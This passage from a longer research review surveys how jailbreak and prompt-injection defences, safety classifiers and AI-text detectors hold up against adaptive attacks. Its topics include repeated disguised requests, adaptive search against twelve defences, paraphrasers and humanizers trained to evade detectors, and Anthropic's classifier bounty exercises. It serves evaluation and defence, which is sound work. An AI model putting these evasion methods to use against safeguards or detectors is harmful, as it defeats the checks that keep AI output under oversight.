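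SAGE's performance against simpler attacks was consistent with its reported 99%. A single attempt with the code disguise succeeded at most 4.7% of the time on the three smaller models, and 100 attempts with random spelling changes succeeded on at most 3 of 100 requests. But 100 attempts with the disguise succeeded on 67 requests for Llama 3.1 8B, 22 for Qwen and 15 for Gemma. (The table's numbers are slightly lower because the team corrected a flaw in the disguise before that run.) Counting only operationally useful answers, as in the grading described earlier, lowers the three counts to 24, 8 and 1.

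SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases a request five times and takes a vote on the results, also did little to stop repeated attempts. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of single disguised attempts from 50% to 33%, but the number of requests that succeeded at least once in 100 attempts fell only from 95 to 93. The test favoured the defence, because the judge that took the vote was given the original, undisguised request.

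### New wording against a separate check

A separate check gives the same verdict on repeated attempts only if the prompt stays the same. On Llama 3.1 8B, the fixed code disguise got harmful answers past LlamaGuard on 13 requests. When the attacker also reworded the request for each attempt, the number rose to 57. Against SAGE, rewording raised the number only from 67 to 74, which could be chance.

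Classifiers also have different weaknesses. LlamaGuard let through at least one version of 53 requests when the attacker varied the spelling and 86 when the attacker paraphrased. For WildGuard, another classifier, the numbers were 93 for spelling and 67 for paraphrasing. A company that tests its classifier with only one kind of variation could therefore badly misjudge how well it works.

Zhang and colleagues standardised letters, capitals and spacing before the WildGuard check, but this did not stop the attack, because all 100 spelling variants of each request remained distinct. Without a classifier, standardising the text raised the success rate of single attempts from 11% to 15%, probably because it made the requests easier for the model to read.

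They recommend a separate check that gives fixed verdicts, and suggest combining it with SAGE because the two fail against different attacks. They did not test the combination against disguised requests with new wording, which got past each defence when it was used alone. They also did not measure how much extra time and computation the check would need, or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

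### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

An attacker who can see that an attempt failed will usually try something different. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Researchers had typically tested such defences on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general search programs that had small computing budgets and were not adapted to the defence.

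Nasr and colleagues instead chose an attack method for each defence and let it learn from failed attempts. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the twelve defences. Circuit breaking failed on every HarmBench request. The adaptive search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, from a reported 2% on a fixed test to 96%.

Most of the defences target prompt injection, so many of the tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles tasks such as messages and travel bookings. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Spotlighting marks parts of the text to help the model tell which to trust. PromptGuard, Model Armor and PIGuard are classifiers. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions.

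| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The medians leave out cases where the search did not succeed within 800 attempts. PIGuard gave the most protection, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Results also varied by model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and 49% with PIGuard.

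As a group, people did even better than the search program. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. Much of the group's advantage came from having many people try independently. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program, which had only one run per scenario.

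The contest also shows that a defence can make each attempt much less likely to succeed and still fail. In one MELON scenario, the success rate per submission against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. Participants still found 69 successful attacks on MELON across the models.

Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try as hard as they can to break their own defences, using attackers who know the design and have large budgets. They recommend automated search but warn that a defence that survives it may still be insecure, so people should attack it as well. Someone should also check apparent successes, because search programs learn to fool automated judges. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims.

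Fixed tests can even make an attack appear to improve a model's safety. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) reported that a fixed set of jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7% across the tested models. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, however, the jailbreaks produced fewer unsafe answers than the plain requests. A real attacker would notice this and go back to the plain request.

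Nasr and colleagues' results are strong evidence that published attack success rates near zero can be meaningless, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks of deployed systems. Only two of the twelve defences were tested on harmful requests from users. When attacking classifiers, the search program could see their confidence scores, which a company would normally hide. The contest participants didn't know which defences they faced, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions.

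*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later reported a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. On the small model Qwen3 4B, the highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

### Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement

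Some designs stop an attack even when it fools the model. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. A malicious web page can't add a step to a plan that is already fixed. But such an agent can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence setups against more than 20,000 attacks from a program that learned over hundreds of rounds. The program tried to extract secrets the model was supposed to protect. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

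If those attempts had been independent, zero leaks would put the success rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. The result may not carry over to jailbreaks, because software can search an answer for a known secret, but nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon.

### When the attacker is another model

Many automated attacks use one language model to write prompts against another, so the attacker improves as models do. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how attack success depends on the abilities of both models. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models on 50 HarmBench requests, with four attack programs and up to 25 attempts per request. The team used open models as attackers and removed their refusal training so that they would cooperate.

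They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and targets with higher scores were generally harder to break. For a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the two scores. With logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), the median fit was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79.

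Under this formula, an attacker that scores 60% on the exam succeeds on about 8% of requests against a target that scores 80%. An attacker that scores 80% succeeds on 31%, and one that scores 90% succeeds on 65%. An unchanged deployed model therefore becomes easier to attack each time someone releases a stronger open model. If attackers and targets improve at the same pace on the logit scale, the formula predicts no change in the success rate.

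Repeated attempts also reduced the attacker's need for good judgement. Some of these programs use a judge model to evaluate the target's answers and select the most promising prompts. A better judge improved the success rate of the top-ranked prompt, but the judge's quality hardly mattered when the attacker could use all 25 prompts.

Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. They assume a human tester's ability corresponds to an exam score of 89.8%. The formula then gives a success rate of 31% against a target with the same score and 11% against one that scores 95%.

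This forecast is much less certain than the results for pairs of models. An academic exam may be a poor measure of how well a person can manipulate a chatbot, and people share tricks and learn from one request to the next. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group beat an automated search that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores in social-science subjects than with scores in science and engineering, which fits the idea that persuasion matters but doesn't prove it.

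Safety training can also matter more than the capability gap. Llama 3 8B and the three Llama 2 models, among the oldest tested, were much harder to break than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Llama 3 8B had been trained against similar attacks. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing harmless requests, so part of their resistance probably made them less useful to ordinary users.

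### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and letting them reason for longer might help them recognise attacks they weren't trained on. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this idea in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. When the rules were unambiguous, such as "solve this sum and ignore the marked text", attack success often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

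Harmful requests were more difficult to defend against. Longer reasoning steadily improved the models' resistance to a fixed collection of 35 jailbreaks. But it made little difference against a program that rewrote the request after each failure, and the program usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge, which still counted an answer as a successful attack when the program had removed the harmful intent from the request. This happened often, and answering such a request might no longer have broken OpenAI's rules.

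They also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The average number of attempts per success rose from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest. If the attempts were independent, the success probability p per attempt would have fallen from about 9% to 4.4%. An attacker can offset this improvement by making about twice as many attempts.

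In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in open models. Their prompts told QwQ-32B to ignore injected instructions, and the share it ignored rose from about 35% to 75% when they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Refusals of harmful requests changed little, with Qwen3 8B refusing about 70% at every limit.

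Reasoning can also leak harmful content if users can read it, and each extra token is another chance for that to happen, even if the final answer is a refusal. Wu and colleagues judged only the reasoning text on harmful requests and found that resistance fell by 20–40 percentage points as the limit on reasoning tokens rose. Hiding the reasoning prevents users from reading it directly, though attackers may find ways to extract it.

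Other experiments found that reasoning can weaken refusals. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) reported that, for almost all the models tested, jailbreaks succeeded more often with reasoning switched on. In a pilot for *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), the open model s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when its reasoning was cut short and 80% when the prompt encouraged very long reasoning. So an attacker who can get a model to reason for longer may make it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

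One reason may be that whether a model refuses is often settled before it reasons. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on four open models' internal activity at the first reasoning token. It predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. If the prompt largely determines the outcome, attackers should gain more from rewording it than from resending it.

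Switching reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and none of the four models became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three became more willing to answer both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. Ri and colleagues found that existing methods for making models reason about safety mostly increased refusals of harmless requests too.

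If the outcome is settled early in a model's reasoning, a defence could redirect the first steps. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) did this and cut attack success by up to 57.6% on a collection of existing jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks were not designed to beat the new defence, so an attacker who adapts to it could do considerably better.

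## Experiments: paraphrase against AI-text detectors and watermarks

Rewording can get a request past a refusal, and it can also hide machine-written text from a detector. Researchers first measured its effect on detection in 2023, using detectors and language models that are now obsolete. Today's commercial detectors are far better on unaltered text, but tests of how well they detect rewritten text have produced widely different results.

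### The 2023 experiments

Krishna and colleagues trained a paraphraser called DIPPER on pairs of English translations of the same foreign novels, which taught it to reword whole paragraphs. Users can set how many words it changes and how much it reorders the content. In one test, GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, continued Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens, and DIPPER rewrote each continuation once. The table gives the share of texts that each detector caught with its threshold set to flag 1% of human text.

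| Detector | Unaltered text | Lightest rewrite | Heaviest rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark (green list) | 100% | 97.1% | 57.2% |
| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 28.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 19.2% | 14.8% |
| GPTZero | 13.9% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

On an automatic similarity measure, 94% of the heaviest rewrites were at least as close to the original as two human translations of the same passage are to each other on average.

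OpenAI's classifier and GPTZero caught so little unaltered text that their results reflect the weakness of detectors at the time more than the effect of paraphrasing. OpenAI withdrew its classifier that July because of its low accuracy. DetectGPT is a better test because it had worked fairly well on this model's unaltered text, and it caught almost none of the text after paraphrasing. The watermark held up best against paraphrasing.

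DIPPER paraphrased each text only once. Sadasivan and colleagues measured how much more an attacker gains from several attempts, using a small paraphraser against a detector that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2 text. One paraphrase lowered the detection rate from 100% to about 92%, again with 1% of human texts flagged. When the attacker could check ten paraphrases of each passage against the detector and keep the best, the rate fell to 80%. It would have fallen to 43% if each paraphrase had an independent 8% chance of evading detection. Some passages were evidently much harder to disguise than others, just as some harmful requests are much harder to jailbreak.

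Researchers also fed each rewritten version back into the paraphraser. On watermarked news passages of about 300 tokens, one round with DIPPER lowered the detection rate from 99.8% to 80.7%, and one round with Llama 2 7B lowered it to 54.6%. After five rounds, the rate was below 20%. In a test on a smaller model's text, an attacker who could query the detector and pick whichever of the five versions best evaded it lowered the rate to 4%.

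Repeated rewriting reduced quality somewhat. Crowd workers rated DIPPER's versions at least 4 out of 5 for preserving the content in 70% of cases (the paper's introduction gives 77%) and for grammar in 89%. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser, the share with a good content rating fell from 92% after the first round to 80% after the fifth. Most facts survived, as a model that answered questions from the passages got 97% right with the originals and at least 95.5% with any rewritten version. A spammer could easily accept this loss, and a student could fix the worst sentences by hand.

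### How much text a damaged watermark needs

A longer text can make up for a weaker watermark, because the watermark test's z-score grows with the square root of the text's length. Sadasivan and colleagues found that on passages of 50 or 100 tokens, the test did no better than chance after repeated rewriting.

The 57.2% catch rate in the table can be used to estimate roughly how much text the test needs to catch 95% of rewritten texts. A test that flags 1% of human text has a threshold of z = 2.33. If it catches 57% of rewritten texts at 300 tokens, their average score is about 2.5. To catch 95%, the average must rise to about 4.0, which takes (4.0/2.5)², or about 2.5, times as much text, or 750 tokens. If the tester accepts only one false accusation in 100,000, the threshold rises to 4.26 and the required length to about 1,700 tokens. After five rounds of rewriting, the catch rate at 300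 tokens is 20%, and the test would need about 2,100 tokens at the 1% setting.

These estimates assume that every rewritten text keeps the same share of green words. In practice, some keep a smaller share and would need to be longer for the watermark to be detected. The estimates still suggest that one round of machine paraphrasing can hide the watermark in a product review but often not in a dissertation.

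### Evasion by prompt alone

An attacker may not need a separate paraphraser. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can be Guided to Evade AI-Generated Text Detection*, built prompts that led GPT-3.5 to write less detectable text. An automated search produced each prompt from 40 human-written examples for about one dollar. The researchers tested six detectors on essays, answers to questions and fake reviews, with 200 machine and 200 human texts for each task. The detectors' AUROC fell by about 0.5 on average, and GPTZero's fell from 0.78 to 0.18 on the essays.

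An AUROC of 0.18 means the detector usually gives the human text the higher score. Someone who knew about the attack could reverse the detector's rule and get 0.82. A detector that couldn't tell machine text from human text would have an AUROC near 0.5, so a very low AUROC doesn't show that the two have become indistinguishable.

### Searching a record of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which the provider stores every output of its model. When someone submits a suspicious text, the system searches the stored outputs for one with similar content, and flags the text if the match is close enough. A paraphrase changes the style but keeps most of the content, so it should still match. The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved for detectors does not rule out this defence, because the record gives the provider information that the text alone does not contain.

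With 1% of human texts flagged, searching a record of 3,000 outputs caught 97.8% of the heaviest rewrites of GPT-2 XL's 300-token answers, while the watermark caught 55.8%. In records of 15 million outputs, the search caught 97.3% of rewritten passages based on novels and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia.

A larger record contains more accidental matches, so the threshold has to rise. Going from one million to 15 million outputs lowered the detection rate by one percentage point on the novels and 9.6 points on Wikipedia. ChatGPT had about two billion visits a month in 2023, over 130 times the size of the largest record tested. If the Wikipedia rate kept falling by 9.6 points with every 15-fold increase, it would be about 63% after one month of storage. Krishna and colleagues are more optimistic because they used a basic search method and commercial search engines handle far larger collections.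 The method also does poorly on very short text. It caught fewer than a quarter of rewritten passages cut to 20 tokens, and its performance levelled off at around 50 tokens.

Storage is a minor problem. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs would take up 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. Cooperation among providers is harder to arrange. Each provider can search only its own record, so a teacher would have to ask all of them, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record. The record is also a privacy risk, since even a yes-or-no answer can reveal that some user received a particular text. Krishna and colleagues suggest restricting the service to trusted users such as teachers and limiting how many texts each can check. These limits would also make it harder for attackers to test drafts against the record.

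Repeated paraphrasing also weakened the defence of searching stored model outputs for a match. Sadasivan and colleagues stored 1,000 machine-written news passages and found that the search caught almost all of them after one round of paraphrasing with DIPPER, but fewer than 60% after five. One likely reason is that the better of the two search methods Krishna and colleagues tried relies on shared words, and each round removes more of them. Their other method compares meanings, but it did worse even after one round.

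The record also makes it possible to frame someone. If a teacher asks the model to paraphrase a student's own essay, the provider stores the paraphrase, and the student's essay then matches it. This worked every time in Sadasivan and colleagues' experiment. Dates in the record would clear the student only if the student could prove when the essay was written. Forging a green-list watermark took far more work because it required a million queries to the model to estimate the lists for 181 common words.

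### Paraphrasers trained against detectors

Unlike DIPPER, which was trained without feedback from a detector, newer paraphrasers learn directly from detectors' scores. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) rewarded a small open model for rewrites that two open detectors rated as human. It then tested the model against those detectors and two others, using about 14,700 machine texts and 15,300 human texts of 100 to 500 tokens. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human texts, the four detectors caught an average of 45% of unaltered machine texts, 28% after ordinary paraphrasing and 2.4% after paraphrasing by the StealthRL model.

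The strongest of the four detectors was the one released with MAGE, a large collection of human and machine texts. It caught 84% of unaltered texts but only 9% of StealthRL's rewrites, even though StealthRL had never trained against it. The attacker needed one rewrite per text and did not query any detector during the test. The MAGE detector's AUROC was still 0.89 after the attack, but a detector can rank most texts correctly and still be nearly useless at the low false-positive rates that an accusation of cheating requires.

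The rewrites were poor, however. A language model acting as judge gave them 2.5 out of 5 for quality and 2.6 for similarity to the original, compared with 3.8 and 4.1 for ordinary paraphrases. The rewrites also remained distinguishable from human text on Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models. Its AUROC fell to 0.055, meaning that nearly every rewrite got a lower machine score than nearly every human text. A defender could therefore also flag texts with unusually low scores, though this would add some false positives.

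*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addressed the quality problem by requiring rewrites to stay above a set level of similarity to the original. With the MAGE detector set to flag 1% of human texts, the paper's paraphraser lowered its catch rate from 92% to 4%, while ordinary paraphrasing lowered it only to 72%. Both kinds of rewrite had about the same similarity score (0.86 and 0.85), but the score compares words in context, so it could miss a wrong number or a dropped "not". Reversing the Binoculars detector's score would help much less against this paraphraser than against StealthRL, because in the same test its AUROC was 0.12 away from 0.5 for this paraphraser and 0.45 away for StealthRL.

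Training a detector on text designed to fool it helps against some of these attacks. RADAR, from 2023, was trained this way. At its default threshold, it caught 72% of unaltered machine texts in the MAGE collection and 64% after Wang and colleagues rewrote them with a paraphraser trained against the MAGE detector. It caught 99% of StealthRL's rewrites, a larger share than it caught of the unaltered texts.

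But RADAR caught far fewer AI texts when Wang and colleagues trained a paraphraser against it, on another collection of texts. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, it caught 37% of unaltered AI texts, 17% after ordinary paraphrasing and 4% after the targeted attack. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests of model defences.

The attack can be much less effective if the attacker trains the paraphraser against the wrong detector. On that collection, the MAGE detector missed 86% of texts from the paraphraser trained against it, but only 19% of those from the one trained against RADAR. An institution could therefore gain some protection by keeping its choice of detector secret or by using several that work differently. This protection is limited, because three other open detectors each missed at least 84% of the texts from the paraphraser trained against RADAR.

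These last miss rates come from default thresholds and can be misleading without false positive rates, because a detector that flags almost everything will seem very robust to paraphrasing. *Who Writes What* (2025) measured false positives on human texts at a threshold of 0.5. RADAR flagged 3.5% of the texts, Binoculars flagged none, and GLTR, an older statistical detector, flagged 99.3%.

### Commercial detectors on unaltered and imitative text

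None of the experiments with trained paraphrasers tested a current commercial detector, and current commercial detectors are much stronger than the open ones. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts and caught every text by recent models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran a larger test in 2026 with passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages written before 2022, while Originality.ai flagged 4%. Each detector missed at most 1% of 297 passages that three current models wrote from a plain prompt. Zero flags among 495 passages is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 0.6%. Pangram reports a rate of about one in 10,000, and confirming that would take about 30,000 human passages with no flags.

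Epoch AI also showed the models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style, on the same topics as the plain prompts. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Pangram's figure falls to 6% if a verdict of "Mixed" (part human, part machine) counts as a catch. Scientific writing was hardest to detect, with 24–29% missed. Unlike Lu and colleagues, Epoch AI did not tune its prompt against a detector, so a determined attacker could probably evade detection more often with prompting alone.

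### Humanizers

A humanizer is a commercial service that rewrites machine text so that detectors miss it. Three independent tests of humanizers gave very different results.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, had four models write a counterpart to each, and ran the machine texts through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to evade detection. The detector Pangram still caught nearly all the longer texts. Originality.ai missed around 5% of longer texts and up to 21% of shorter ones. GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres.

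Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, used another service, Undetectable AI, on reviews of scientific papers. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used it on abstracts. They started from 642 published abstracts and had Gemini 3 Flash write three new versions of each, two by revising the abstract and one from the article alone. The table shows one comparable group of texts from each test. For the abstracts, this is the group from 2013–2015, which predates chatbots.

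| Texts and humanizer | Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught before | Machine texts caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews by GPT-4.1, about 80 words; StealthGPT | Pangram | 0.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| | GPTZero | 2.4% | 99.5% | 32% |
| Peer reviews, about 350 words; Undetectable AI | Pangram | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| | GPTZero | 1% | 97% | 87% |
| Abstracts, about 180 words; Undetectable AI version 11 | Pangram | 0% | 81% | 1.5% |
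| | GPTZero | 0% | 56% | 4% |

Pangram did far better than GPTZero against StealthGPT, but labelled fewer of the humanized peer reviews as machine-written. It labelled another 48% of those reviews "Mixed", so it flagged machine involvement in 93% of them. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold using the same passages they tested it on, which makes all the detectors' results look somewhat better than they should.

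The two results for Undetectable AI are hard to reconcile. Most of Karr and colleagues' machine texts were revisions of human abstracts, which are harder to detect, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. A third of the texts were abstracts that Gemini wrote from the article alone, and Pangram caught 97% of these before they were humanized. Afterwards it caught 1.5% of all the rewrites, so it caught at most 4.5% of that third.

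The "Mixed" label probably doesn't explain the difference either. Pangram's average score on the humanized versions of more recent abstracts was 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the 3.4% of texts that it flagged scored close to 1, they would be enough to produce that average, so the rest must have scored close to 0, with few borderline cases.

That leaves the versions of the humanizer and detectors, the humanizer's settings, and the type and length of the text. Nobody has varied these one at a time. Humanizer and detector companies keep updating their products, so a published detection rate applies only to the versions tested and may soon be out of date.

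The quality of the humanized texts is also unclear, because Karr and colleagues did not check whether the abstracts kept their scientific meaning. The humanizer made texts about 27% longer on average and reduced the variety of their vocabulary. A buyer who doesn't understand the subject could submit an undetected text full of errors.

In the peer-review test, Pangram and Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker successor to DetectGPT, both caught every fully machine-written review before humanizing. After humanizing, Fast-DetectGPT and two other free, open detectors classified every review as human.

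### Short texts

Most of these experiments used passages of a few hundred words, while many product reviews and social media posts are much shorter. Jabarian and Imas separately examined passages of under 50 words, with 160 machine texts from each model. Excluding news, which had only about nine texts per model, Pangram missed 0% to 7% of the machine texts, depending on the model and genre, and GPTZero missed 0% to 20%. Their false-positive rates reached 2.5% and 3.3%, respectively. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages because they were too short.

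Those results are good for such short texts, but the passages were unaltered. After StealthGPT rewrote them, Pangram's miss rate also rose as texts got shorter, though it remained low.

### Mixed human and machine writing

Laboratory tests usually compare fully human texts with fully machine-written ones, but many people write a draft themselves and ask a model to improve it. To imitate this, Saha and colleagues had models polish the grammar and clarity of human reviews from before 2020. They told the models to preserve the content and discarded versions more than a quarter longer than the original. On the more varied part of their collection, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%, compared with 0% and 1% of the unpolished ones.

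What counts as an error depends on the conference's AI policy. If the policy allows polishing with AI, about 3% of honest reviewers would be falsely accused. If it forbids all use of AI, Pangram misses most of the polished reviews, because it labelled 75% of them "Human".

Other studies found much higher rates. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve human abstracts, and Pangram flagged 64–80% of the results and GPTZero 38–49%, depending on the period. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Llama 2 7B made extremely minor edits to human texts, and Pangram then flagged 43% of them and GPTZero 65%.

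The amount of editing probably explains much of the gap between the two 2026 studies. Karr and colleagues asked the model for better, more human-sounding prose and did not limit it to corrections. Saha and colleagues found that models often add new content unless the prompt forbids it, and that Pangram flagged about 20% of reviews polished with looser prompts. When a model expanded reviewers' notes into full reviews, Pangram labelled over 90% of them "AI". The opinions in those reviews came from people, but these detectors respond to who chose the words.

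An honest writer can therefore be more likely to be flagged than a dishonest one. In the test by Karr and colleagues, an author who had Gemini improve their own abstract was far more likely to be flagged than someone who had Gemini write the abstract and then used a humanizer. Using a humanizer can also make text more likely to be flagged. When Saha and colleagues humanized polished human reviews, as a reviewer worried about detection might, the share GPTZero labeled "AI" rose from 3% to 66%, while Pangram's share barely changed.

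### Non-native writers

Errors on mixed writing probably affect second-language writers most, because they have good reasons to use a model for translation or correction. Saha and colleagues found that human reviews translated by a language model produced false positives at rates similar to polished ones, while edits like those of an ordinary grammar checker did not. Karr and colleagues did not test translation or compare groups of writers.

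The tests that found low false-positive rates for current detectors used text such as published fiction, news, blogs and scientific papers. Some of the writers were surely non-native speakers, but the tests did not report results for them separately. A near-zero false-positive rate on professional prose therefore doesn't show whether current detectors still flag non-native writers' essays as often as 2023 detectors did.

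## Red-team exercises against classifiers built for deployment

Before relying on a classifier to guard a model, a company can red-team the classifier by paying people to attack it. A benchmark's fixed prompts make systems easy to compare, but people who can earn thousands of dollars change their approach when a prompt fails, and they can find weaknesses that no benchmark tests for.

The results are harder to interpret, however. One tester may send thousands of failed prompts to learn what a classifier blocks, then find a strategy that works on nearly every question. Another may give up after an hour. Dividing successes by attempts roughly measures how much effort this group needed, for the money offered, to find a serious weakness. It does not give the per-attempt success probability p of any particular attack, because the attempts are not independent draws. Effort is also hard to standardise,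 since an hour from someone who has broken five earlier models is worth far more than an hour from a beginner.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

Anthropic has run several such exercises on its Constitutional Classifiers. A model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues permitted explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals and forbade help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

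The team removed refusals from the generated examples and added harmless requests written by contractors. They also had a model write new attacks for training, based on descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. The permitted categories are essential because a classifier trained without examples of acceptable chemistry may learn to block the whole subject.

When a new danger or type of attack appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real ones. At a fixed false-positive rate, classifiers generally caught more attacks when they were larger or trained on more data.

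### The 3,000-hour exercise

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and about 183 actively took part. They had two months to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. An automated grader checked each answer against a list of details that a model without safeguards typically gave. An answer passed if it scored at least half that model's average.

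None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. However, nine reports passed on more than six questions when graders required half the detail an unguarded model gives, and these would count as universal if the standard were passing on most questions at that level. When graders required the full detail, no report passed on more than five.

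Sharma and colleagues think many of the passing answers were less useful than their scores suggest. The most successful testers often softened a question until it was nearly harmless, or got very long answers that happened to mention many items on the list, so their success came partly from weaknesses in the grader rather than in the classifier.

Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that testers spent 4,720 hours red-teaming, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The often-quoted figure of 3,000 hours is the low end of this estimate. They calibrated the estimate with the testers' own reports, which may have made it too high. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in 4,720 hours would still be compatible with a rate of about one every 1,600 hours.

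The exercise also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak worked because the software sent up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

### A version that customers could use

In this exercise, no single way of transforming the text got the prototype to answer all ten test questions. However, the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result did not show that a usable system would resist such attacks. The later version for chemical weapons refused far less and blocked over 95% of the attacks it was tested on, but Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automatically generated attacks.

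The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. This was too few to be statistically significant, though the increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Covering more weapons led to more refusals. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

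### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a classifier system that covered chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four did in the last two.

Anthropic judged that one of the four winners had found a universal jailbreak. Another winner's method was borderline because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the method for some questions. The other two got all eight answers but did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal method. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. It did not announce cash prizes until the third day, so the five days without a winner are weak evidence of how long the system would resist people who expected money from the start.

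The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared. A real attacker, however, would have more than a week.

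Participants in the demonstration found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, while those in the other exercise found none in 4,720. That difference could be due to chance, and the exercises also used different questions and gave participants different feedback, so the results do not show which system was stronger. The demonstration did show that a motivated crowd could break such a system within days.

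### Judging the answer together with the request

Coded answers were one way around the older design. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers could also scatter a harmful question through a long, harmless-looking text so that the input classifier missed it.

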